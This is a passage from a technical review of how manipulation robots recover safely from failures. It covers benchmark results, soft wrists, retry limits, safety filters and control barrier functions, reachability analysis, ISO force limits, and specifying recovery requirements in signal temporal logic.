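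The results cover seven policies. On the household tasks, 29% to 42% of each policy's runs broke at least one rule. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. On tasks of similar complexity, failed runs also triggered more events, which Huang and colleagues attribute to retries, repeated grasps and incidental contacts. This suggests that struggling policies take more actions and take them less safely. But failed runs would look worse even without any dangerous retries, because a drop breaks a rule and may also make the run fail. SafeManip doesn't report a separate violation rate for recovery attempts, so neither benchmark measures how safe recoveries are.

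The monitor's counting method may also miss some of the harm done during recovery. After a violation, the monitor records how long the problem lasts, but it does not count another violation of the same rule until a reset condition is met. The paper describes the condition for a lost grasp as a safe grasp followed by a release. If the bowl slips again on the second try, that slip may therefore extend the first violation instead of counting as a new one. The contact rule has a tolerance of 20 time steps, or one second. If a contact must last that long to count, the monitor would not count a quick knock that sends the glass over the edge.

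Both benchmarks rely on exact position and contact data from the simulator. Huang and colleagues warn against assuming that their violation rates apply to other robots or settings, and Cui and colleagues note that simulation leaves out the unpredictable behaviour of real people.

### Handling a fragile dish

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine models wrote and ran code to move a virtual Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task. The models persistently struggled to grasp objects. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack.

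In a separate experiment, the robot had to handle a breakable dish. The models were told it was fragile, but seven of them broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score in the main test. Laurente-Ticong does not state whether all nine models took part or give the number of attempts. That number matters because a model that breaks the dish in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of breaking it at least once in five attempts.

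This experiment tests careful handling rather than recovery, since nothing had to go wrong before the robot picked up the dish. It is still relevant to systems in which a language model plans the repair, because a model can have information that an object is fragile and still produce movements that break it. Adding "the bowl may be cracked" to a repair instruction would therefore not be enough to protect the bowl.

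### Gentler contact through a soft wrist

Hardware can make retries gentler even when the software makes mistakes. Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation*, put a wrist with three springs between a rigid arm and its gripper. The springs yield when the gripper meets resistance. With a wrist that yields by a millimetre for every newton, the fourth correction in the example of the repeated grasps would press on the table with about 11 newtons instead of 240.

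The robot in the study had to insert a peg into a hole. It lowered the peg onto the surface, slid it sideways until its tip caught the edge of the hole, straightened it and pushed it in. After each step, GPT-4o judged the result from position measurements and camera images. If the step had failed, GPT-4o gave a probable cause and new target positions, and the robot tried again from the sliding step or a later one. Because the springs can compress only a limited distance, a movement stopped immediately if the arm compressed them beyond a set limit.

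In simulation, the system inserted the peg in 83% of attempts. The peg could be tilted by up to 5 degrees in the gripper, the hole could be 20 millimetres from its expected position, and friction could be five times the normal value. Shirasaka and colleagues argue that retries remain safe because the wrist limits the contact force. The mechanics support this, but the success rate does not measure how hard the robot pressed. The simulation also assumed that the peg never slipped in the gripper, so it did not test drops.

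A soft wrist helps most when the arm pushes against something that can withstand a small force, such as a table or a hand. It does little to protect the glass, which tips at 0.7 newtons. With the same wrist, moving the arm's target less than a millimetre past the point of contact at the rim would be enough to tip the glass.

### When to give up

Each failed attempt is evidence that the next one may fail too. Suppose that in half of all scenes the arm has a 50% chance of picking up the bowl on each try, and in the other half it can't pick it up at all, perhaps because the rim is too greasy. After *n* failures, the chance that the next try succeeds is

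0.5 / (1 + 2<sup>*n*</sup>).

The chance of success is 25% on the first try but only 3% on the fifth. If every try has a 2% chance of knocking over a glass, first tries produce about 12 successes for each accident, and fifth tries about 1.5. The ratio gets worse if the robot presses harder each time.

A limit on attempts therefore makes sense, and a low limit may not reduce success much. In Landeg and Tambe's tests, allowing five retreats instead of one hardly changed π0.5's success rate. But risk depends on more than the number of attempts. Three light touches on a bowl on an empty table are less dangerous than one hard push beside a glass. A robot could also stop once the force or the movement of nearby objects reaches a limit, as the soft-wrist system does when its springs compress too far.

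When the robot gives up, it can request help. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which hands control to a person when the situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, up to a set limit on human help. They point out that such a system must call early enough to prevent the failure, but not so often that it wastes people's time. Because help is limited, the robot could use up its requests before the most dangerous case arises if many things go wrong at once.

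KnowNo, published in 2023, instead uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction discards the unlikely ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. This works well if two bowls have fallen and the instruction could mean either. But KnowNo doesn't check whether a step is dangerous, so if the model is confident that it should push the glass aside, the robot won't ask.

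A request for help also takes time to answer. Nobody can respond before a rolling bowl falls off the table, so help is useful mainly once the scene has settled. The robot needs a safe position while it waits, so it may first have to put down what it is holding and move away from people.

A robot has the most reason to ask for help early when a mistake could not be undone. An arm that fails to lift an upright bowl from the middle of the table can usually try again, but if it pushes a glass near the edge, it may knock the glass off and break it. The robot should need much more certainty before a step like that, and sometimes it should ask for help without trying, even if the step would probably succeed.

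A bowl that fell on the floor is still dirty when it is back on the table, even though it may look the same on camera as it did before the fall. A recovery system therefore needs a record of what has happened to each object. A rule in SafeManip requires a similar record. After touching raw food, the robot must not pick up ready-to-eat food until the robot has been cleaned, no matter how many other steps come in between.

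## Safety filters and backup controllers

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network policy will never push a glass off a table or trap someone's hand. Engineers can instead add a smaller component that can overrule the policy. If they can prove that this component always steps in early enough and that its own actions are safe, the robot will stay within its safety limits however badly the policy behaves.

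The idea is older than today's learned policies. In 1998, Seto, Krogh and colleagues described an arrangement called Simplex as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system runs. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the task well but which nobody has verified;
- a backup controller, which is simpler and verified, and only has to keep the system safe;
- a monitor, which checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over;
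- a switch, which gives control to the backup before that stops being true.

For the arm with the bowl, the learned policy is the untrusted controller, and the backup might slow the arm, lift it clear of the table and hold it there. Unlike the failure monitors described earlier, a Simplex monitor does not check whether the task is succeeding. The policy can drop the bowl repeatedly without triggering a switch to the backup, as long as the backup could still take over safely.

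Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. A safety filter is the component that checks each proposed action. Some filters switch to a backup controller, while others change the action just enough to make it safe.

The approach suits robots that correct themselves because the proof does not depend on the policy. It still holds after developers retrain the policy or a planner produces a new sequence of steps. But the robot must not be able to change the filter. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that improve their own models and software, including their recovery logic and controller code. If such a robot can also rewrite the filter, the proof may no longer apply after the first edit.

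### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A filter needs a precise definition of safety. A safe set is a set of states in which the robot must remain. The set is forward invariant under a controller if every motion that starts inside it stays inside. The set must exclude both collisions and states from which the robot can't avoid one. For example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, 1 centimetre from someone's hand, can't stop in time.

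A control barrier function *h* measures how much room is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only actions for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The robot may use up its remaining room, but only at a rate proportional to how much is left. In the fastest permitted approach, d*h*/d*t* = −α*h*, so *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e<sup>−α*t*</sup>, which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. Any slower approach leaves more room than this, so the robot never crosses the boundary.

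Let *h* be the distance *d* between the arm and a person. The distance shrinks at the closing speed *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α*d*.

With α = 2 per second and *d* = 0.3 metres, the closing speed must not exceed 0.6 metres per second. At 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2. If the policy commands 1 metre per second toward a person 0.3 metres away and 0.3 metres per second sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. The closing speed includes the person's movement, so if someone reaches toward the arm at 0.5 metres per second from 0.3 metres away, the arm may approach at no more than 0.1. If they reach at 0.8, it must back away at 0.2 or faster.

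This calculation assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. An arm moving exactly at the limit has to decelerate at α²*d*, which is 1.2 metres per second squared at a distance of 0.3 metres and 4 at 1 metre. If the motors can manage only 3, an arm moving at the limit can't brake hard enough to stay within it at distances over 0.75 metres. Capping the speed at 1.5 metres per second solves this, because the arm then reaches the limit only within 0.75 metres.

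In general, a barrier function is valid only if the robot always has some action that satisfies its condition. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) that a filter can find the nearest permitted action with a standard optimisation, but a valid barrier function is hard to find for systems with many dimensions.

### Reachability analysis

Engineers can also compute the safe set instead of designing a formula for it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes reachability analysis as a way to determine whether a system can ever get from one state to another, such as a collision. For a safety filter, engineers run the calculation backwards from the failures to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid them.

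Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, set out a common version of this calculation, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let ℓ(*s*) be a safety margin that is negative when the robot has failed, for example when the arm has hit the glass. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state is

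*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}.

A state's value is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it always takes the safest action. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. For example, an arm that approaches a glass at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If braking is its only option, the value is already negative when the arm is 20 centimetres from the glass. The calculation also gives the safest action in every state, so it provides both a monitor and a backup controller.

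The traditional method is difficult to use because it takes so much computation. It divides each dimension of the state into a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, one position and one speed give 10,000 states. A seven-jointed arm has seven positions and seven speeds, which give 10<sup>28</sup> states without including the bowl or the glass.

Some systems examine only the proposed movement and check whether any state the robot could reach while following it overlaps an obstacle. Wan and colleagues caution that formal guarantees hold only if the written criteria, the estimated state and the assumed dynamics accurately represent the task.

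### Learning the unsafe region from images

A spill is hard to describe with a formula. Nakamura and colleagues therefore developed the latent safety filter, which learns what failure looks like and does the reachability calculation inside a world model. It works as follows:

1. The world model trains on recordings of the robot, including accidents. It turns camera images into a latent, a set of numbers that summarises the scene, and learns how each action changes it.
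2. People label the images in which something has gone wrong. A small network learns to recognise these failures from the latent, and its output serves as the margin ℓ.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions estimates *V* and trains a backup policy. The real robot doesn't have to cause any more accidents at this stage.
4. In use, the world model predicts the latent that would follow the proposed action. If its value is too low, the backup policy acts instead.

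Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a real arm handling an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling. To get a policy that was likely to spill, they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs on its own (reported as 73.4%) and in 4 of 15 with the filter (reported as 26.4%). In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out.

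The difference is probably real, but the 95% interval for the filtered policy is wide, from 11% to 52%. The researchers also counted only runs in which the robot had grasped the bag, so the result doesn't show how the filter behaves when the robot retries a missed grasp.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened too late. A filter could fail in the same way with a cracked bowl.

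Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation of the latent safety filter lacks formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the value estimate can combine. The filter can overrule the policy, as in the original idea, but the networks it relies on are themselves unproven.

Later work tries to allow for these errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains the filter against disturbances added to the world model's predictions. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the prediction error during the run and uses the lowest safety value within that range of error. It sets the range by adaptive conformal inference. As with alarm thresholds, the guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to each moment.

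Safety filters make some errors because they lack relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax overheats. It compares a filter that uses only ordinary images with one that also uses infrared images, which show heat directly.

Missing information can also make a filter too cautious. Suppose the latent records where a glass stands but not whether it is full. Pushing an empty glass aside may be safe when pushing a full one causes a spill, but the filter can't tell them apart and so must treat both alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this excess caution by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and calculating the overlap, which is the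 share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse all the safe actions in the same cells. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, such a filter must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions.

Practical filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting refusals. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task, holding each to the same limit on accepted unsafe actions. The filter that used a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

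Conformal prediction can set a limit on the share of unsafe actions that a filter misses, using recorded unsafe actions instead of successful runs. With a 5% limit, a policy that proposes 100 unsafe actions may get about five past the filter. The method makes the usual assumption that new cases resemble the recorded ones. The robot's safety also depends on a backup controller that works each time the filter refuses an action.

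### Certifying a return to a trusted mode

To prove that a controller never leaves the safe set, most of these methods need a model that is accurate throughout the set. Berrueta and colleagues object to this requirement because models are usually least reliable at the set's edges, where tyres slide or a robot makes contact with something. They propose certifying only that the robot can return to a trusted mode of control. They call this "recovery", but it does not include picking up a dropped object or finishing the task.

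The trusted mode follows a reference path, surrounded by a "tube" of states from which it can get back to that path. Let *L* be the robot's distance from the path, in a measure chosen for the purpose, and let *r* be the radius of the tube. If the robot switches at time τ from anywhere inside the tube, then

*L*(*t*) ≤ e<sup>−γ(*t*−τ)</sup>*L*(τ),

where γ is the guaranteed rate of return. A disturbance of size δ, such as wind or an error in the model, pushes against this return. At the edge of the tube, the trusted mode pulls the robot inwards at a rate of at least γ*r*, so the robot stays inside as long as δ is no larger than γ*r*. It ends up within about δ/γ of the path.

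While the untrusted policy is in control, the monitor predicts when the policy would leave the tube and schedules a switch before then. Switching at any time before the exit is safe, so a poorly chosen time reduces performance but not safety.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- the trusted mode pulls the robot toward the path from everywhere in the tube, which engineers must verify beforehand;
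- every state in the tube is safe, and the trusted mode never needs more than the motors can deliver;
- disturbances stay below the limit;
- the robot can measure its state well enough to tell whether it is inside the tube.

The argument still requires invariance, since the robot must stay inside the tube, but only the trusted mode needs an accurate model. Earlier work on backup controllers also limited the need for an accurate model in this way. The new certificate adds a guaranteed rate of return and a measurable margin for disturbances.

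In simulation, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle of uncertain size 20 times. It arrived safely every time, taking 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for an established method that blends the policy's commands with a backup controller's. With a standard barrier-function filter, the quadrotor crashed in all 20 trials, but Berrueta and colleagues had set the filter to avoid a ball with a radius of 30 centimetres, when the real obstacle extended 66 to 80 centimetres from its centre. The crashes are poor evidence against barrier functions because the filter was given the wrong obstacle.

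The tubes for these flights allowed at most 8 centimetres of deviation, and the guaranteed return was slow, with the deviation halving about every five seconds. The quadrotor stayed in its tube even when some gusts exceeded the limit in the proof, although the theorem did not cover those cases.

The physical test used a full-size racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. In 30 minutes, the system switched eight times from an aggressive racing line to a conservative one. After each switch, the car's combined sideways error and drift rate fell from between 0.25 and 0.80 to below 0.09. The onboard computer used approximations of the exact calculations. In the recovery the paper describes in detail, the sideways error peaked below 0.5 metres, although the tube allowed up to 1.41 metres when the car wasn't drifting further. Switching early is sensible, but this recovery therefore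 did not test the edge of the tube. The test included no run without the monitor, so it is unclear how many of the eight switches prevented an accident.

Neither test involved manipulation, and the method would be hard to extend to the bowl. It could certify that an arm returns to a safe retreat path. But the proof requires control that steadily reduces the distance to the reference, and the arm cannot bring a rolling bowl closer to where it should be until the gripper touches it. Contact then changes the forces abruptly, while the proof assumes smooth dynamics. The certificate also covers only a single switch. A robot that backs off and then resumes its task needs a certified return to the untrusted mode, which Berrueta and colleagues leave for future work.

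### Recovery RL

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) uses a similar switch but learns both the monitor and the backup. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk that an action will eventually lead to a violation. If the risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce it takes over. The task policy regains control once it proposes an acceptable action. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations and keep learning while the task policy trains.

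| | Recoverability certificate | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to switch | The robot is about to leave a certified tube | The estimated risk is too high |
| What it needs | An accurate model of the trusted mode | Recorded violations |
| Evidence of safety | A proof, if its assumptions hold | Test results |
| Return to the task | Not covered by the proof | When the estimated risk falls |
| Tests | Simulated quadrotor, racing car | Simulated manipulation and navigation, physical obstacle avoidance |

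Recovery RL can be used for manipulation because it needs no equations for how objects slide, tip or roll, but its safety depends on the critic and the threshold. Nakamura and colleagues showed how much the threshold can matter by testing SQRL, a filter that, like Recovery RL, combines a learned risk estimate with a policy trained to minimise risk. In their simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Each result comes from 50 runs.

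| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold reduced accidents only from 14 to 11 and prevented the robot from finishing most runs. With the latent safety filter, the robot finished more runs but still had ten accidents in 50 runs.

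### Speed, separation and contact limits

Some safety limits don't require predicting how the scene will change. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, describes ways to let people work near a moving robot. Engineers can enforce its limits with safety-rated equipment separate from the policy, so the limits hold whatever the policy commands.

One approach is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the required distance is

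*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *B* + *C*.

Here *v*<sub>h</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, *T*<sub>r</sub> is the system's reaction time, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the robot's stopping time, *B* is its braking distance, and *C* allows for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach in before the sensors respond. If the person's speed isn't measured, it is usually assumed to be 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds needs a distance of 0.87 metres if *C* is 10 centimetres.

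This is much stricter than the barrier condition in the earlier example, which allowed the arm to approach at 0.6 metres per second from 0.3 metres away. That calculation used the person's actual speed and ignored delays, whereas the separation rule assumes the person could start moving toward the robot at any moment. The rule is hard to apply when a person and a robot share a kitchen table.

The alternative is to permit contact but limit its force and pressure. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for different parts of the body in 2016, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated its content. The specification allows 140 newtons on a hand clamped against something, 280 newtons on a hand in a brief impact, and 65 newtons on a clamped face. The 200-newton threshold in Fan and colleagues' simulated benchmark would therefore let an arm clamp a hand with more force than the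 specification allows.

A force limit also implies a speed limit. If the body acts like a spring with stiffness *k*, the peak force in an impact is about *v*√(*mk*), where *m* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's values give a maximum speed of about 1.4 metres per second against a free hand, but only 0.6 against a chest. The limit is higher for the hand because it is light and moves away when hit.

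Pressure matters when the bowl has broken. A force of 20 newtons is harmless from a padded gripper, but through a shard with a contact area of one square millimetre it produces 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, several times the limit for a hand.

These limits are set to protect people, so an arm that obeys them can still break a glass. The standard covers industrial robots, not robots in homes. The advantage of a force limit built into the arm is that it still works when the cameras miss someone.

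### Errors in perception

A safety proof based on distance holds for the true distance, but the filter only has an estimate. If the camera system overestimates the distance to a person's hand by 5 centimetres, then with α = 2 per second the filter still allows a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second at contact. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error *e* from the estimated distance *d*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*d* − *e*). With a 10-centimetre allowance, the speed limit at an estimated distance of 0.3 metres falls from 0.6 to 0.4 metres per second.

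Such an allowance does not help if the system fails to detect the hand. This failure is more likely during a recovery, when the arm may block the camera's view of a person reaching for the same bowl. The filter could treat every hidden area as occupied, but then the robot could not reach behind the glass to retrieve the bowl.

Distance also becomes a poor measure of safety once contact is part of the task. A robot can't pick up a bowl without touching it, so the filter must exempt the bowl from its collision rule. If the repair plan is to move the glass aside, the filter must exempt the glass too, and so no longer protects it while the robot pushes it. Preventing a fall would require limits on where and how hard the arm pushes, which depend on the glass's weight, contents and friction. Other hazards, such as a cracked or dirty bowl, don't depend on distance.

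### Backups that cause harm

In many machines the backup is an emergency stop, but stopping suddenly can make a robot drop what it is holding. For example, a gripper whose friction can support 6 newtons can hold a 500-gram bowl, which weighs 4.9 newtons, while the arm is still. If the arm is moving sideways at 1 metre per second and stops within 6 centimetres, holding the bowl takes about 6.4 newtons, so it slips. Stopping over 15 centimetres reduces this to 5.2 newtons, which the grip can support, but the arm travels 9 centimetres further towards anyone in its path.

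When the power is cut, some grippers open or go slack and drop the bowl. Others lock, which keeps the bowl from falling but also traps any finger between it and the gripper.

A legged robot may have no safe way to switch off, because it falls if it loses power in the middle of a step. A rigid body with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the foot takes about 0.9 seconds to tip from a lean of 2 degrees to one of 30. The robot's backup controller has to keep it balanced, find a stable stance and perhaps sit it down, which requires working sensors, motors and software. Someone has to verify that whole sequence, so the backup is no longer a small, simple component.

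### When the filter and the recovery block each other

Safety limits can conflict. Suppose a hand approaches the arm at 0.8 metres per second from 0.3 metres away, and the barrier condition requires the arm to retreat at 0.2 metres per second. If a glass stands 5 centimetres behind the arm, the same condition with the same α lets the arm approach the glass at only 0.1 metres per second. No straight retreat satisfies both limits. The filter therefore needs to rank them, and it should normally risk the glass to protect the hand. Engineers who verify each limit separately may miss the conflict.

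A filter can also prevent a recovery from ever finishing. Suppose the bowl is 15 centimetres from someone's hand, and the filter keeps the arm at least 20 centimetres away from people. The policy reaches for the bowl, and the filter stops the arm. A failure monitor detects the lack of progress and starts a retreat, and the policy then reaches for the bowl again. Every component works as designed and no movement breaks a limit, but the arm keeps moving back and forth beside a person.

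Filters that switch to a backup can cause a faster version of this loop, in which the backup moves the arm away until the policy is allowed to act, and the policy immediately brings it back. Engineers can require a larger margin to return control to the policy than to take it away, which slows the switching but doesn't remove the cause. A proof of safety can't guarantee progress, because the person may never move their hand.

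A limit on retreats would not solve this. If the policy then continued alone, as it does in Backtrack, it would keep directing the arm toward the bowl, and the arm would hover at the edge of the forbidden area. It would help more if the filter reported which safety limit blocked the movement. The planner could then wait, choose another repair or ask the person to move their hand.

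## Specifying and testing recovery behaviour

A safety filter can keep an arm away from people and still leave a dropped bowl on the table forever. Before engineers can test a recovery, they have to state what the robot should achieve, how soon, and what it must avoid on the way. For the bowl, a requirement might read:

*Within ten seconds of a drop, the gripper holds the bowl again or the arm is still. The gripper always stays at least 10 centimetres from any person.*

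### From words to a formula

Signal temporal logic, or STL, turns such sentences into a formula that software can check against a recording. It uses the same symbols as SafeManip's rules, □ for "at every moment" and ◇ for "at some later point". It adds time limits in seconds and works on measured quantities such as distance and force. The requirement becomes

□(drop → ◇<sub>[0,10]</sub>(held ∨ still)) ∧ □(*d* ≥ 0.1),

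where → means "if … then", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and *d* is the distance in metres from the gripper to the nearest person. Someone also has to define the words in numbers. Suppose "held" means a grip force *f* of at least 2 newtons on the bowl, and "still" means an arm speed *v* of at most 0.02 metres per second.

Besides a pass or fail, STL gives a number for how close the run came to the boundary. Wan and colleagues call it the satisfaction margin. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and it follows from a few rules:

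- For a single condition, the margin is the distance from the threshold.
- "And" takes the smallest of its margins, and "or" takes the largest.
- "At every moment" takes the smallest margin over time, and "at some later point" takes the largest within the time limit.

Newtons and metres aren't comparable, so it helps to divide each margin by its threshold. The margins are then (*f* − 2)/2 for holding, (0.02 − *v*)/0.02 for stillness and (*d* − 0.1)/0.1 for distance. Here is an invented run in which the bowl slips after two seconds:

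| Time | Grip force | Arm speed | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (drop) | 0 N | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m |
| 4 s | 0 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.35 m |
| 6 s | 0 N | 0.20 m/s | 0.18 m |
| 8 s | 0 N | 0.10 m/s | 0.13 m |
| 10 s | 3 N | 0.10 m/s | 0.22 m |
| 12 s | 3 N | 0.10 m/s | 0.40 m |

The best margin for holding is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, at ten seconds. The best margin for stillness is −4, because the arm never stops. "Or" takes the larger margin, so the first half of the requirement has a margin of 0.5. The smallest distance is 0.13 metres, which gives a margin of 0.3. "And" takes the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3, so the run passes with a margin of 0.3, and the distance rule came closest to failing. If the person had leaned in 5 centimetres further at eight seconds, the margin would have been −0.2, and the run would have failed even though the robot got the bowl back.

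Different scaling could change the size of the margin but not its sign, while a different sampling rate could change the sign. At 0.1 metres per second, the gripper moves 20 centimetres between two rows of this table, so it might have touched the person without the table recording it. With 20 readings per second, it moves half a centimetre between readings.

### Loopholes

A robot can satisfy this formula without recovering. An arm that reverses direction is still for an instant, which is enough to meet the stillness condition. Engineers can prevent this by requiring stillness for two seconds, written □<sub>[0,2]</sub> still. A robot that drops the bowl, grasps it and drops it again every nine seconds also satisfies the formula indefinitely, because each drop starts a new ten-second limit. The requirement therefore needs a cap on the number of drops. It also needs a condition for the glass,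 which it currently omits, and its protection for people must cover the elbow as well as the gripper.

The distance rule has the opposite problem, since a person can violate it by walking up to a motionless arm. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts against the robot.

A robot that never touches the bowl also passes. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 200 simulated household tasks built around written safety rules. Policies without training on the tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed the task in at most 1.8%. In half to four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. After training, the policies completed far more tasks, but 6% to 21% of their successful runs broke a rule. Any safety score should therefore be reported with a task-completion score.

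The ten-second limit also makes the formula easier to test. Without it, "the robot eventually holds the bowl" can't fail until the recording ends, because the robot might always succeed a moment later. Peng and colleagues used only rules whose violations show up at a definite moment. For the same reason, their ordering rules have the form "do not lift the jar until it is closed" and don't require the jar to ever be closed. If they did, an idle robot would break them.

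SafeManip, by Huang and colleagues, attaches rules to properties such as "fragile" or "raw", because writing a rule for every object in a kitchen would take too long. Its catalogue links 262 kinds of objects and fixtures to 60 properties, so the existing rules apply to a new kind of bowl once someone lists its properties.

The same formula can also be used while the robot acts. *STeP* (2026) places an STL requirement between a language-based planner and the low-level control. It returns the margin for each part of the requirement, so the planner can distinguish a late grasp from an approach too close to a person. In Wan and colleagues' method, software predicts the robot's next states and uses conformal prediction to put an error range around the predicted margin. If that range extends below zero, the robot gets a warning several steps before the violation.

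Simply giving a policy the formula is less reliable. Peng and colleagues trained policies with the safety rule left out, stated in plain words, or written as a formula. Among runs of the jar tasks in which the arm touched something relevant, plain words raised the share that were safe by 11 to 13 percentage points, and formulas raised it by 3 to 8. On the stacking tasks, the effects varied, and both versions of the rule made π0.5 less safe.

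### What a proof can cover

Testing checks some runs, whereas a proof would cover every run that can start from a given set of states. Manganaris and colleagues describe a common method called set propagation:

1. Start with a box that contains all the starting states, such as every bowl position within a centimetre of the expected one.
2. Calculate a box that contains every action the network could output for those states.
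3. Calculate a box that contains every state the robot could then reach, and repeat from step 2.
4. If no box overlaps the unsafe region, no run can reach it within the period examined.

Each box has to be slightly too large, because the true set of states rarely has straight sides, and the excess compounds with each step. If each step made the box 5% wider than necessary, a 1-millimetre uncertainty would grow to 13 centimetres after 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps per second. The proof would then fail even for a safe robot. Newer tools use shapes that fit more tightly, and one method extends the calculation to STL by checking whether any starting state leads to a negative margin. But most successes have so far been in small simulations, such as a point mass, a quadrotor or a simplified car.

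These methods cannot verify a bowl-carrying policy, for several reasons. The first is that they must analyse every part of the control loop, including how the camera turns the scene into an image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the robot's physical state. A wide range of positions produces a wide range of images, which gives loose limits on the actions, so the method splits the range of positions into smaller pieces. The resulting proof applies to the generated images, but real images of a kitchen also depend on the lighting, reflections in the glass and what people are wearing.

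Large policies are another obstacle. Most tools handle fairly small networks with simple layers, while VLAs use transformers and often generate actions by refining noise. Manganaris and colleagues mention early attempts to analyse such networks, but none at the scale of a robot policy.

Contact also adds cases to the calculation. If the box of possible states includes some in which a finger touches the rim and some in which it just misses, the calculation has to follow both, and each can split again at the next contact. It also needs limits on friction, and the friction of a wet rim may fall outside them.

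Finally, a planner may combine steps into a sequence that nobody has examined. Engineers could prove that each skill ends in a state from which the next skill can safely start. Manganaris and colleagues see promise in such guarantees, called contracts, but found none applied to learned policies at a practical scale. Proofs about safety filters avoid most of these difficulties because they leave out the policy.

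A more practical option is falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the requirement. Starting from the run above, software could vary the bowl's speed and the person's position in simulation, keeping the changes that reduce the margin, until the margin falls below zero. This works with a policy of any size. If the search finds a violation, engineers have a concrete case to fix, but they don't learn how often it would happen in a kitchen. A violation may still exist even if the search finds none.

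### Who judges the run

Someone or something has to judge which of thousands of test runs caused harm. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and grouped them by who or what does the judging.

| Judge | Cost | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| A person | High, because someone has to watch each run | The run looked right to someone who understands the task |
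| A written rule or formula | Low once the positions and forces are known | The run met the stated conditions, if the measurements were right |
| A trained model | Low per run | The model rates the run as good, which depends on how well its training data fits the case |
| The policy's own signals | Very low | The policy was confident or the scene was familiar |

They conclude that as judgements take fewer resources and come earlier and more often, a high score reveals less about the task. They call this trade-off between availability and credibility "no free checker".

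The survey's account of written rules is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in cost and credibility across types of judge. Written rules cost less to apply than human judgement and give the strongest guarantees in the survey. For some questions they are also more credible, since a distance sensor can reliably tell 9 centimetres from 11 and a person watching a video can't. The cost of using a rule lies in the measurements it needs, which a simulator provides exactly and for free, while a real kitchen needs cameras and software that can make mistakes. The cost and credibility of a rule therefore depend on where engineers apply it as well as on the type of judge.

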